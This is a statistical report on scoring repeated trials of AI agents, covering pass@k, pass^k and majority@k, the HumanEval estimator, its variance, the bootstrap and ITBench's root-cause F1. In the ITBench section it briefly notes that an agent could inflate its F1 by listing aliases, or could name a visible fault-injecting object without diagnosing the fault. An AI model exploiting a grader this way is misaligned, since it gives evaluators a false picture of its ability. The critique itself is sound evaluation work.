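# Pass@k, recall and F1 in repeated trials of AI agents, and bootstrap estimates of them

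## Repeated trials and the scores computed from them

Pass@k is the probability that an AI agent solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Evaluators compute it and other scores after running an agent repeatedly on the same problems. Pass@k can rank two agents differently from the share of attempts that succeed.

An agent here is a language model run in a loop by software called a harness, or scaffold. The model produces text, and the harness reads that text as an action (a web search, a shell command, a database query), carries it out and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model stops. A benchmark is a collection of problems for the agent, which this report calls scenarios and many papers call "tasks". A trial is one complete attempt at one scenario.

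Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a trial from its outcome. A flight-booking agent's transcript may end with the agent saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader turns the outcome into a score, usually pass or fail.

Each scenario has its own success probability p, the chance that the agent would solve it in a new trial. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they record n trials, count the c that succeed, and estimate p as c/n.

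### Why trials of the same scenario differ

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder then draws a token using a pseudo-random number generator. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring tokens. A different draw may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change which action an agent takes. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a customer-support agent that, given the same message, asks a clarifying question in one run, looks up the account in another, and recommends escalation to a human in a third. The result of each step enters the model's context for the next one, so the runs diverge further as they continue. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason,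 Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared the transcripts of coding agents token by token and found that runs often diverge within the first few percent of tokens.

Repeated runs can still differ at temperature zero, even though the decoder then always takes the top-scoring token. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order of addition depends partly on the batch size. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of the scores computed for a given request. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that this is enough to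 change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied.

Completions at temperature zero can differ between runs because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size and with it the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines rejected another popular explanation for this case, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, after repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and getting the same bits every time. The company then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and received 80 different completions. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With replacement routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical, which strongly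 supports this explanation. These routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

The effect does not appear every time. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt, run alone and in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight produced a different text, starting at token 58. One prompt cannot show how often this happens. But an agent's trial may contain dozens of model calls and many thousands of tokens, so it has many more chances to hit a near-tie. Bjarnason and colleagues found that benchmark scores still varied between runs at temperature zero.

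Changes outside the model can also affect the result of a trial. Web pages change, databases gain rows and services time out, and fixing the random seed prevents none of this. The computer the agent works on can matter too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares runs of the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, under six resource limits. Under the strictest limit, a brief spike in memory use could kill a container (the isolated environment the agent runs in) that would otherwise have finished. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under that limit to 0.5% with no limit, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

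Only some of this is noise between trials. Up to about three times the specified resources, errors became rarer but the score did not clearly change, because most of the trials that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose faster than the error rate fell, because the agent could now install large libraries and run heavy test suites, and so solve scenarios in ways the tighter limits had prevented. The extra resources had raised p itself, so p depends on the model, harness and environment together, and trials estimate a single p only while all three stay fixed. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure the effect. If the effect is real, trials run in a single afternoon share a condition and are not quite the independent draws that the formulas below assume.

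Some benchmarks deliberately add another source of chance. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents against a simulated customer, which GPT-4 played from a script that the agent could not see. The database responded to a given action the same way every time, so all the variation came from the wording that the two models sampled. The grader compared the final database with the correct one and checked that the replies contained the required facts. Other benchmarks use a language model as the grader, so the grading can vary too. Anthropic lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of such graders.

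### Four scores from one table

Suppose an agent makes three trials at each of five scenarios, with these results (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure):

| Scenario | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | c/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/3 |

**Mean accuracy**, also called pass@1, is the share of trials that succeed, averaged over scenarios. Seven of the fifteen trials passed, so mean accuracy is 7/15, or 0.467. Averaging the column scores gives the same number. The agent solved 2, 2 and 3 of the five scenarios in its three passes through the benchmark, for scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.467. An evaluator who ran the benchmark only once would have reported 0.4 or 0.6, depending on chance.

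**Pass@3** counts a scenario as solved if any of its three trials succeeded. Scenarios 1 to 4 qualify, which gives 4/5, or 0.8.

**Pass^3** (read "pass hat 3") requires all three trials to succeed. Only scenario 1 meets this requirement, so the score is 0.2. Yao and colleagues proposed this measure because a customer-service agent has to get the same request right every time.

**Majority@3** is the share of scenarios solved in more than half of the trials. In the table, scenarios 1 and 2 qualify, so the score is 0.4. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used this measure for agents that diagnose failures in computer systems, and called the difference between pass@k and majority@k the "reliability gap". The gap in the table is also 0.4.

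Counting rows is enough here because n and k are both 3. When n is larger than k, evaluators use a formula that averages over every choice of k trials from the n. This formula became widely used with the HumanEval coding benchmark.

The right score for a given use depends largely on how easy and safe it is to check an answer. If a program must pass a set of unit tests, a developer can generate ten versions and keep whichever passes, so pass@10 suits this use. An engineer with ten conflicting diagnoses of an outage has no such test. As Jha and colleagues argue, checking a diagnosis there means trying a repair on the live system, which is risky, so one correct answer among the ten is worth much less.

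### Why pass@k is not a rescaled mean

For a single scenario the arithmetic is short. A trial fails with probability 1 − p. If trials are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and, since all k succeed with probability p multiplied by itself k times,

pass^k = p^k.

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that passes each trial with probability p = 0.75. Over three trials, the agent has about a 42% chance (0.75^3) of passing all three and about a 98% chance of passing at least one.

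A benchmark averages these quantities over scenarios with different success probabilities, and the average depends on how those probabilities are distributed. Suppose agent A has p = 0.5 on every scenario, while agent B has p = 1 on half of the scenarios and p = 0 on the rest.

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pass@3 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Pass^3 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
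| Majority@3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Agent A solves each task with probability p = 0.5 in each trial, so its pass@3 is 1 − 0.5^3 = 0.875 and its pass^3 is 0.5^3 = 0.125. Agent B always solves the same half of the benchmark and never solves the other half, so its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 0.5. Both agents have a mean accuracy of 0.5. Their majority@3 is also the same here, because agent A succeeds in at least two of three trials exactly half the time.

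Ranking agents by pass@k can reverse their order by mean accuracy. An agent with p = 0.4 on every scenario has a lower mean accuracy than agent B, but its pass@3 is 1 − 0.6^3 = 0.784, compared with 0.5 for B.

This happens because pass@k rises more slowly as p increases. With k = 3, raising p from 0 to 0.5 lifts a scenario's pass@3 from 0 to 0.875, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only another 0.125. The same number of successes therefore gives a higher pass@k when spread over many scenarios than when concentrated in a few. For any benchmark with mean accuracy m, pass@k lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k, with agent B at the bottom and agent A at the top. Pass^k lies between m^k and m, with agent A at the bottom and agent B at the top.

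So for k above 1, the score has to be computed for each scenario separately and then averaged, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) note in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Putting agent B's overall mean of 0.5 into the formula would give a pass@3 of 0.875, when the true figure is 0.5. For a scenario with p somewhere in the middle, pass@k climbs toward 100% and pass^k falls toward 0% as k grows. This is the common description of the two metrics, and Anthropic gives it too, with the two far apart by k = 10. But on a benchmark where the agent always solves some scenarios and never solves others, pass@k levels off below 100% and pass^k levels off above zero.

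### Precision, recall and F1

In some scenarios the agent must give a list, which can be partly right. Suppose an online shop has become very slow and three components are at fault. The agent names five components, two of which are among the three.

- Recall is the share of true items that the agent found: 2/3, or 0.667.
- Precision is the share of reported items that are true: 2/5, or 0.4.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.5.

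Precision and recall are each easy to inflate alone. An agent that names thirty components, including all three culprits, has perfect recall but a precision of 0.1. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18 because it is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller value.

When a trial is scored by recall or F1, it yields a number between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or a failure, so "at least one success" has to be redefined. The usual extension takes the best score among the k trials for each scenario and averages these best scores over scenarios. The resulting metrics are called pass@k recall and pass@k F1.

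### Estimates, intervals and the bootstrap

The 0.467 computed from the table is a point estimate, a best guess at the agent's true mean accuracy. Three more trials per scenario would probably have given a different estimate. A confidence interval puts a range around the estimate. The label "95%" describes the method that produced the range. If the whole experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the method's coverage, which can be well below 95%.

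Textbooks give formulas for the interval around a simple mean, but formulas are harder to find for a statistic such as the average of best-of-three F1 scores. In 1979 the statistician Bradley Efron proposed the bootstrap, a general method that doesn't need such a formula. Repeating the experiment thousands of times to see how much the score varies would be too expensive, so the bootstrap treats the recorded data as if they were the whole population. It draws a new sample of the same size with replacement, so that some records appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the score. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the recomputed scores estimates the spread that real repetitions would show.

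One draw from the five scenarios in the table might be scenarios 2, 2, 5, 1 and 3, whose mean accuracy is 0.533. Another might be 3, 4, 5, 5 and 1, with a mean of 0.333. Normally a computer makes a few thousand such draws at random, but five scenarios allow only 3,125 ordered draws, so it can go through them all. Their means have a standard deviation of 0.152, which is the bootstrap's estimate of the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value). Cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the means leaves a 95% interval from 0.2 to 0.8, which is very wide because there is so little data.

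The bootstrap doesn't need a separate formula for each score, so the same resamples can be used for pass@3 or F1. Its weakness is that it assumes the recorded data represent the real population, so anything missing from the data is also missing from every resample.

### A fixed benchmark or the population behind it

Those draws resampled scenarios. Keeping all five scenarios and redrawing the three trials within each gives a standard error of 0.094 for the table, well below 0.152. Both figures are correct, but 0.152 estimates how much the score would vary with a new set of scenarios, while 0.094 estimates how much it would vary with new trials on the same five.

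Milletarì and Kundu distinguish two questions an evaluator may have. The first is how the agent performs on exactly the scenarios in the benchmark. Chance then enters only through the trials, and running enough of them makes the uncertainty as small as the evaluator likes. The second is how the agent would perform on a wider population that the scenarios represent, such as all the outages an operations team might face. Even knowing p exactly for every scenario in the benchmark would then leave uncertainty about how the agent would do on the others.

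For mean accuracy, their result for the wider population fits on one line. With M scenarios and n trials of each,

variance = [variance of p across scenarios + average of p(1 − p)/n] / M.

The standard error is the square root of this. More trials shrink only the second term in the brackets, while more scenarios shrink everything.

Agents A and B are again the two extremes. With 100 scenarios and three trials each, agent A's score has a standard error of 0.029, which comes entirely from variation between trials because its p is the same in every scenario. Agent B gets the same results in every trial, so its score has a standard error of zero on the fixed benchmark. As an estimate for the wider population of scenarios, the same score has a standard error of 0.05, which more trials would not reduce.

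Treating every trial as independent evidence about the population understates the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 scenarios, with success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and ran 20 trials of each. The mean was 0.4825, with a standard error of 0.073 when the analysis grouped trials by scenario. Treating the 400 results as if they came from 400 different scenarios gave a standard error of 0.025, about a third as large, and more trials of the same 20 scenarios would have reduced it further.

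The formula assumes that the scenarios are independent draws from the population of interest. Benchmark designers often choose scenarios by hand or write several variations on one theme, in which case the calculation may need a different model of how the scenarios were selected. Running more trials will not correct an unrepresentative mix of scenarios.

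## HumanEval: estimating pass@k from a larger set of trials

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short Python programming problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced it along with Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on code from GitHub. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. A trial is one generated function, written without tools or a harness, but pass@k is calculated the same way for an agent's trials.

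Most earlier work scored a generated program by its similarity to a reference solution. This works poorly for code because two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. When Chen and colleagues computed one such similarity score for Codex's programs, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably. They therefore ran every program against unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, and counted it as correct only if it passed them all.

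Unit tests also made pass@k a sensible criterion, since a developer can run every program and keep one that passes. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Codex-S, a version trained further on standalone functions, went from 37.7% to 77.5%. Chen and colleagues also chose one of the 100 Codex-S programs without using the tests, by taking the one with the highest average log-probability per token. That program was correct for 44.5% of the problems, so most of the gain from 100 samples depended on being able to run the tests.

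### Counting groups of k trials

Chen and colleagues took pass@k from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, who generated exactly k programs per problem and reported the share of problems with at least one success. That method is right on average, but its results vary a lot between experiments. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 programs per problem and used them to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

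Suppose an evaluator has recorded n trials of a scenario, of which c succeeded. If the evaluator had run only k trials, they could have been any k of these n. The estimate of pass@k is the share of these groups of k that contain at least one success.

Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The n trials form C(n, k) different groups of k. Since n − c trials failed, C(n − c, k) of the groups consist entirely of failures, and every other group has at least one success. This gives

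estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Each group is drawn without replacement, so no trial appears in it twice. If fewer than k trials failed, every group contains at least one success and the estimate is 1. The formula works only up to k = n.

With n = 5, c = 1 and k = 3, there are ten groups of three trials. If trial 1 was the success, the four groups without it are {2, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 5} and {3, 4, 5}. The other six contain it, so the estimate is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

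The binomial coefficients soon become unwieldy. C(200, 100) has 59 digits, and dividing numbers of that size can cost precision. Chen and colleagues published a short script that multiplies ordinary fractions one at a time instead. One way to write the product, which Milletarì and Kundu also use, is

1 − (n − c)/n × (n − c − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1).

The first fraction is the chance that a trial drawn at random from the record is a failure, the next is the chance that a second draw is also a failure, and so on for k draws. In the example, the fractions are 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, and their product is again 0.4.

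### Why the estimator is unbiased

The k independent trials in any one group all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected share of all-failure groups is also (1 − p)^k. This holds even though the groups share trials and so are not independent, because the expected value of an average does not depend on independence. The estimate is one minus this share, so its expected value is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is pass@k.

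Chen and colleagues proved the same thing from the distribution of c. The chance of exactly i successes in n trials is C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i). Their proof uses the identity

C(n, i) × C(n − i, k) = C(n, k) × C(n − k, i).

Both sides count the ways to label i trials as successes and pick k of the others. With this identity, the expected share of all-failure groups becomes (1 − p)^k times the sum over i of C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − k − i). That sum includes all the binomial probabilities for n − k trials, so it equals 1.

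For a numerical check with n = 5, k = 3 and p = 0.2, the true pass@3 is 1 − 0.8^3 = 0.488.

| Successes c | Chance of this c | Estimate of pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.328 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.205 | 0.9 |
| 3 or more | 0.058 | 1 |

The average of the possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.488, although no single experiment can give that value. The shortcut of substituting c/n for p, which is equivalent to drawing with replacement, gives estimates that are too low on average.

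The same argument applies to pass^k. All k trials in a group succeed if they are all among the c successes, so the unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which Yao and colleagues gave in *τ-bench*.

### The variance, and why n should exceed k

When n equals k, there is only one group of k trials, so the estimate for a scenario is 1 if any trial succeeded and 0 if none did. With eight trials, one success counts the same as eight. Evaluators still set n equal to k when trials are expensive. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents on chains of successive requests, gave each model eight attempts at each chain and counted pass@8 directly. There were 44 chains that no model completed on its first attempt, and 19 that no model completed in eight attempts.

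Additional trials help because they show how often the agent succeeds as well as whether it can. Milletarì and Kundu give an exact formula for the resulting variance, based on the overlap between groups. Pick two groups of k at random, and suppose they have r trials in common. Together they contain 2k − r different trials, so both fail entirely with probability (1 − p)^(2k − r). For two groups with nothing in common, the probability is (1 − p)^(2k). The difference between these probabilities is the covariance that the shared trials cause, and averaging it over all possible overlaps gives

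variance = sum over r from 1 to k of w(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)],

where w(r) = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) is the chance of an overlap of exactly r. As n grows, two random groups seldom share a trial and the variance shrinks. Replacing 1 − p by p gives the variance for pass^k.

The table below shows the standard errors for p = 0.2 and k = 3. The last column is for a fixed benchmark of 100 such scenarios.

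| Trials n | One scenario | 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.365 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.174 | 0.017 |
| 200 | 0.054 | 0.005 |

An evaluator with nine trials could also split them into three separate groups of three and average the three results. This gives a standard error of 0.289, compared with 0.264 for averaging over all 84 overlapping groups of three, which requires no additional trials. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) restates a general 1948 bound by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, which implies that the variance with n trials is at most k/n times the variance with k trials. Running ten times as many trials therefore reduces the variance to a tenth or less of its value with k trials.

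The precision of the estimate thus depends on how large n is relative to k, and 200 samples are not many when k is 100. Chen and colleagues show one HumanEval problem that the 12-billion-parameter Codex solves with probability 0.005, so the true pass@100 for that problem is 0.394. With 200 samples, there is a 37% chance that none pass, which gives an estimate of 0, while a single success gives 0.5. The standard error is 0.32, compared with 0.49 for 100 samples. The estimate for a single hard problem is therefore poor, though averaging over all 164 problems makes the benchmark score much steadier.

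Evaluators don't know p, so they substitute c/n for it in the variance formula. This gives a standard error of zero whenever all trials fail or all succeed, which is clearly too low.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation requires that trials be independent given the scenario, that they all come from the same agent, and that the grader make no errors.

The trials are assumed to be independent only given the scenario. In *BOBA*, any two models agreed on whether a chain passed or failed in 63–90% of cases, compared with 46–54% expected by chance. Such agreement would be expected if some chains are harder than others. An agent's own trials at a hard scenario also tend to fail together, but that scenario's low p already accounts for this. The assumption does not hold when one trial affects another, or when something other than the scenario makes several trials more likely to have the same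 result.

Caching is an extreme case. If a server stores the model's replies and reuses them for identical requests, ten "trials" may be ten copies of one. With p = 0.2, the estimate of pass@10 would then be 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. Its average would be 0.2, while the pass@10 of ten independent trials is 0.893. Shared memory can instead raise the score. An agent that finds the previous trial's notes or half-finished patch in its working directory starts with an advantage, so its success is partly due to the earlier trial. Evaluators need to reset the environment between trials to prevent this.

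Some agents are meant to learn from a failed attempt and try again. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on its first attempt and, if that fails, 0.5 after reading the log of the failure. It solves the scenario within two attempts with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.36 for two independent trials. The subset formula cannot estimate the 0.6, because the second attempt is not interchangeable with the first. To estimate it, an evaluator can treat the whole sequence of attempts as one trial and repeat it from a clean start.

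Some failed attempts would succeed on a second try even without such memory, so *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a study of agents fixing Python bugs, used retries without memory as the baseline. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested agents on visual puzzles played through a graphical interface and retried each of 24 failed attempts under three memory conditions. It found no evidence that memory affected completion in these 72 retries or in a follow-up of 54, but with 24 retries per condition, the main comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

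The requirement that all trials come from a single agent is easy to break by pooling results. If five trials come from an agent that always succeeds and five from one that never does, the pooled formula gives a pass@2 of 1 − 10/45 = 0.778. The two agents' own scores are 1 and 0, and running each of them once would always solve the scenario. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), which compares debugging interfaces for agents, has a formula for running each of k different agents once. It subtracts the product of the agents' failure shares, (n − c)/n, from 1. This is unbiased as long as the agents' trials are independent and each agent has its own separate set of trials.

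An agent run with different settings is also a different agent. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100, probably because a higher temperature produces more varied programs. Reporting the best score at each k is legitimate, but the two scores then come from different configurations, so a curve drawn through them is not the pass@k curve of either configuration.

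The effect of grading errors on pass@k can grow with k. If an agent can't solve a scenario but the tests wrongly accept 2% of its attempts, pass@1 is 0.02, pass@10 is 0.18 and pass@100 is 0.87. HumanEval's tests were too lenient in places, and a later version, HumanEval+, added more tests. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored an eight-billion-parameter model on both versions. With one decoding method, the stricter tests lowered pass@1 from 0.732 to 0.684 and pass@k from 0.950 to 0.911. The two drops were about the same, which would fit tests that wrongly accept programs on particular problems rather than at random.

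### Test cases counted as trials

*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder mistake. Some code sets n to the number of unit tests run on a single submission and c to the number that passed. Those tests are all part of the same trial, and they tend to pass or fail together. In the paper's example, one agent passes 4 of 10 tests and another passes 2 of 5. Both pass 40% of their tests and have failed their only trial. Putting the test counts into the formula gives a "pass@5" of 0.976 for the first agent and 1.000 for the second, a difference due only to the sizes of their test suites.

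Jiang and colleagues then simulated three agents with eight trials at each of ten tasks. The misapplied formula gave an average score of 0.966 and the correct one 0.042. The gap is this large in large part because the simulated trials often pass many of their tests but rarely the 95% needed for success. In a small pilot on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, Claude Code attempted each of five issues once. It passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but resolved only one issue. One of the failed patches passed all 644 tests of existing behaviour but neither of the two tests for the requested change.

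The mistake is real, but it is unclear how common it is. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to current practice in general, but the code they examine comes from their own framework, CodeBench. Their remedy, "reliability@k", is Chen and colleagues' estimator with n set back to the number of trials. The name is misleading because the score rises with k and one success is enough to earn credit. Pass^k is closer to what most people mean by reliability.

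### The formula in recent agent research

Other recent papers count whole attempts, as Chen and colleagues did. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, applied the estimator to agents that call tools, query databases and revise code over many turns, with k up to 128. They tested whether reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding successful attempts, lets it solve new scenarios or only makes it solve familiar ones more often. If the gain were only in consistency, the original model should catch up at large k, but the trained agents stayed ahead as k increased. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QuestA*, had found the opposite on mathematics problems, where a model trained on easy problems fell behind the original at large k.

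The result for agents also depended on how many turns each trial allowed. With k fixed at 8, the trained agents' advantage shrank under tight turn limits and reversed on some tasks. The turn limit, like temperature, changes p, so a pass@k score should be reported with both settings.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same estimator for pass-or-fail rewards and extends it to rewards on a continuous scale. The extended version takes the highest reward in each possible group of k and averages these over all groups. Sorting the n rewards avoids listing the groups, because each reward can be weighted by the chance that it is the highest in a random group. The same calculation works for any score between 0 and 1, including recall and F1.

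## ITBench: pass@k recall and F1 in root-cause diagnosis

IBM's benchmark ITBench tests AI agents on finding the causes of incidents in online services and repairing them, along with tasks in compliance and cost management. It began with 102 scenarios. Jha, Arora and colleagues reported in *ITBench* (2025) that agents built on the best models of the time resolved 11.4% of the incident scenarios.

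The broken system runs on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. The agent receives a snapshot of the incident containing alerts, logs (messages that programs write as they run), metrics (measurements such as memory use) and traces (records of a request's path between services). The agent must list the entities that caused the failure and leave out those that were only affected by it. An entity can be a service, a configuration file or a pod, which is a small group of containers that run together.

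In Scenario 1, a changed configuration file makes a load generator send far more requests than usual. The proxy that receives them slows down and returns errors. The alerts point to the proxy, but the correct answer is the configuration file and the load generator.

### Scoring a list with a language model

Kubernetes adds generated suffixes to pod names, and several entities can stand for the same component, so requiring exact name matches would reject many correct answers. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, the January 2026 study that introduced the "reliability gap", Jha and colleagues instead had a language model compare each report with the correct answer. The correct answer includes groups of aliases, and an agent gets credit for naming any member of a group, such as the load generator's service instead of its pod.

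The judge then calculates precision, recall and F1. It counts each alias group once for recall, but its instructions have no such rule for precision. If an agent names the load generator's pod, its service and one component that is not a cause, the instructions, read literally, give a precision of 2/3, although the agent found one cause and gave one wrong answer. An agent could therefore raise its F1 by listing aliases.

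Scores from different judges are hard to compare. Kuvshinova and Jin (2026), in *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, scored their own ITBench agent with one fixed judge and chose not to compare its results with a published baseline that used another. They also tested how much their agent's F1 depended on the benchmark. Removing hints about particular kinds of fault from the prompt cut its F1 from 0.947 to 0.696 on the same 19 scenarios. The labelled cause was often the object that had injected the fault. The agent could see that object in the snapshot and name it without finding the first service the fault harmed. An agent with a high F1 on ITBench may therefore do worse on unfamiliar outages.

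### ReAct and EoG over three trials

Jha and colleagues compared two agent designs on 35 scenarios, with three trials of each. In ReAct, a common design, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and everything it reads accumulates in one context. In their own design, EoG ("Explanations over Graphs"), an ordinary program keeps a map of the dependencies between components and chooses what to examine next. The model sees one component and its neighbours at a time and labels the component healthy, a symptom or an origin, or defers judgement. When a label changes, the program has the model reconsider the neighbours. In one example from the paper, a database that has run out of memory appears to be the root cause until traffic figures show that a flash sale upstream overloaded it.

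All scores in the table are percentages.

| Model | Design | Pass@3 F1 | Majority@3 F1 | Pass@3 recall | Majority@3 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | ReAct | 22.9 | 8.6 | 22.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | EoG | 88.9 | 86.1 | 91.4 | 88.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | ReAct | 28.6 | 5.7 | 28.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | EoG | 84.1 | 79.4 | 94.3 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | ReAct | 88.6 | 74.3 | 94.3 | 74.3 |
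| Gemini 3 Flash | EoG | 94.5 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 94.3 |
| Kimi K2 | ReAct | 48.6 | 28.6 | 48.6 | 28.6 |
| Kimi K2 | EoG | 85.3 | 83.0 | 91.4 | 88.6 |

Each of the 35 scenarios counts for 2.9 percentage points. GPT-5.1 found the cause at least once in 8 scenarios with ReAct and in 32 with EoG. Neither chance nor the amount of input can explain this difference of 24 scenarios. An EoG trial used about 1.8 million input tokens and a ReAct trial about 0.8 million, so three ReAct trials used more than one EoG trial.

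EoG improves Gemini 3 Flash's majority@3 recall much more than its pass@3 recall. Majority@3 recall rises from 74.3 to 94.3, a gain of seven scenarios, while pass@3 recall rises from 94.3 to 97.1, a gain of one. Jha and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores. A rough calculation that treats the two majority@3 scores as independent puts their difference at about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real. Some of the added consistency may come from EoG making all its model calls at temperature zero.

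The paper's headline figure is a sevenfold average gain in majority@3 F1. This is the average of the four models' ratios, which are about 10, 14, 1.2 and 2.9. The two large ratios come from models that scored close to zero with ReAct, so a single extra scenario would have changed them a great deal. Averaging the scores first gives 85.2 for EoG and 29.3 for ReAct, a ratio of 2.9.

The reliability gap is also hard to interpret alone, because an agent that always fails has a gap of zero, as does one that always succeeds. With three pass-or-fail trials, the gap is pass@3 minus majority@3, which equals the share of scenarios that the agent solved exactly once. For a scenario with success probability p, the chance of this is 3p(1 − p)^2, which is zero at p = 0, peaks at 0.444 when p = 1/3 and returns to zero at p = 1. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both run with ReAct, have the same F1 gap of 14.3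 points, although one has a majority@3 F1 of 8.6 and the other 74.3.

In another experiment, Jha and colleagues gave the ReAct agent EoG's procedure as written instructions, without the program that carries it out. With these instructions, GPT-5.1's pass@3 recall rose from 22.9 to 40.0, but its majority@3 recall fell from 11.4 to 2.9.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.4 and 0.0 in the same experiment. If these scores are converted to counts, it solved 25 scenarios exactly once and none twice. Independent trials would produce at most 15.6 such scenarios on average, because the chance of exactly one success never exceeds 0.444, and they would produce 25 or more in fewer than one in 800 experiments. Jha and colleagues think that following the procedure while reasoning about the incident overwhelmed the models. That could explain a low success rate, but not why successes never repeated. Something may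 have spoiled entire runs, or the scores in this experiment may mean something else.

### From pass@3 and majority@3 back to the mean

The table leaves out mean recall, but a related article, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026), reports it for three of the models. The article studied ITBench agents built on Codex, the OpenAI software that also ran the ReAct agent. Mean recall was 75.5% for Gemini 3 Flash over 100 trials, 28.6% for Kimi K2 over 105 and 12.4% for GPT-OSS-120B over 105.

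These figures are related to those in the table because, with three pass-or-fail trials per scenario, mean accuracy is the average of pass@3, majority@3 and pass^3. A scenario with one success counts toward pass@3 only, one with two successes also counts toward majority@3, and one with three counts toward all three scores.

For Kimi K2, 28.6% of 105 trials is 30 successes. The table implies that 17 scenarios had at least one success and 10 had at least two, which leaves 3 with three successes (30 = 17 + 10 + 3). The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives 13 = 10 + 2 + 1. Both remainders, 3 and 1, are plausible whole numbers, so the article and the paper probably describe the same trials. If so, Kimi K2 with ReAct has a mean recall of 28.6%, a pass@3 of 48.6%, a majority@3 of 28.6% and a pass^3 of 8.6%.

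### A pass@3 F1 without a definition

Jha and colleagues use the usual pass-or-fail definition of pass@k. Recall fits it fairly well, because a scenario with one cause has a recall of either 0 or 1. F1 doesn't, because an agent that names the cause and one innocent component scores 0.67. The paper gives no rule for turning this into a success or for averaging it, and it does not define majority@3 F1 either. (The natural choice for majority@3 would be the middle of the three scores, which for passes and failures is the same as a majority.)

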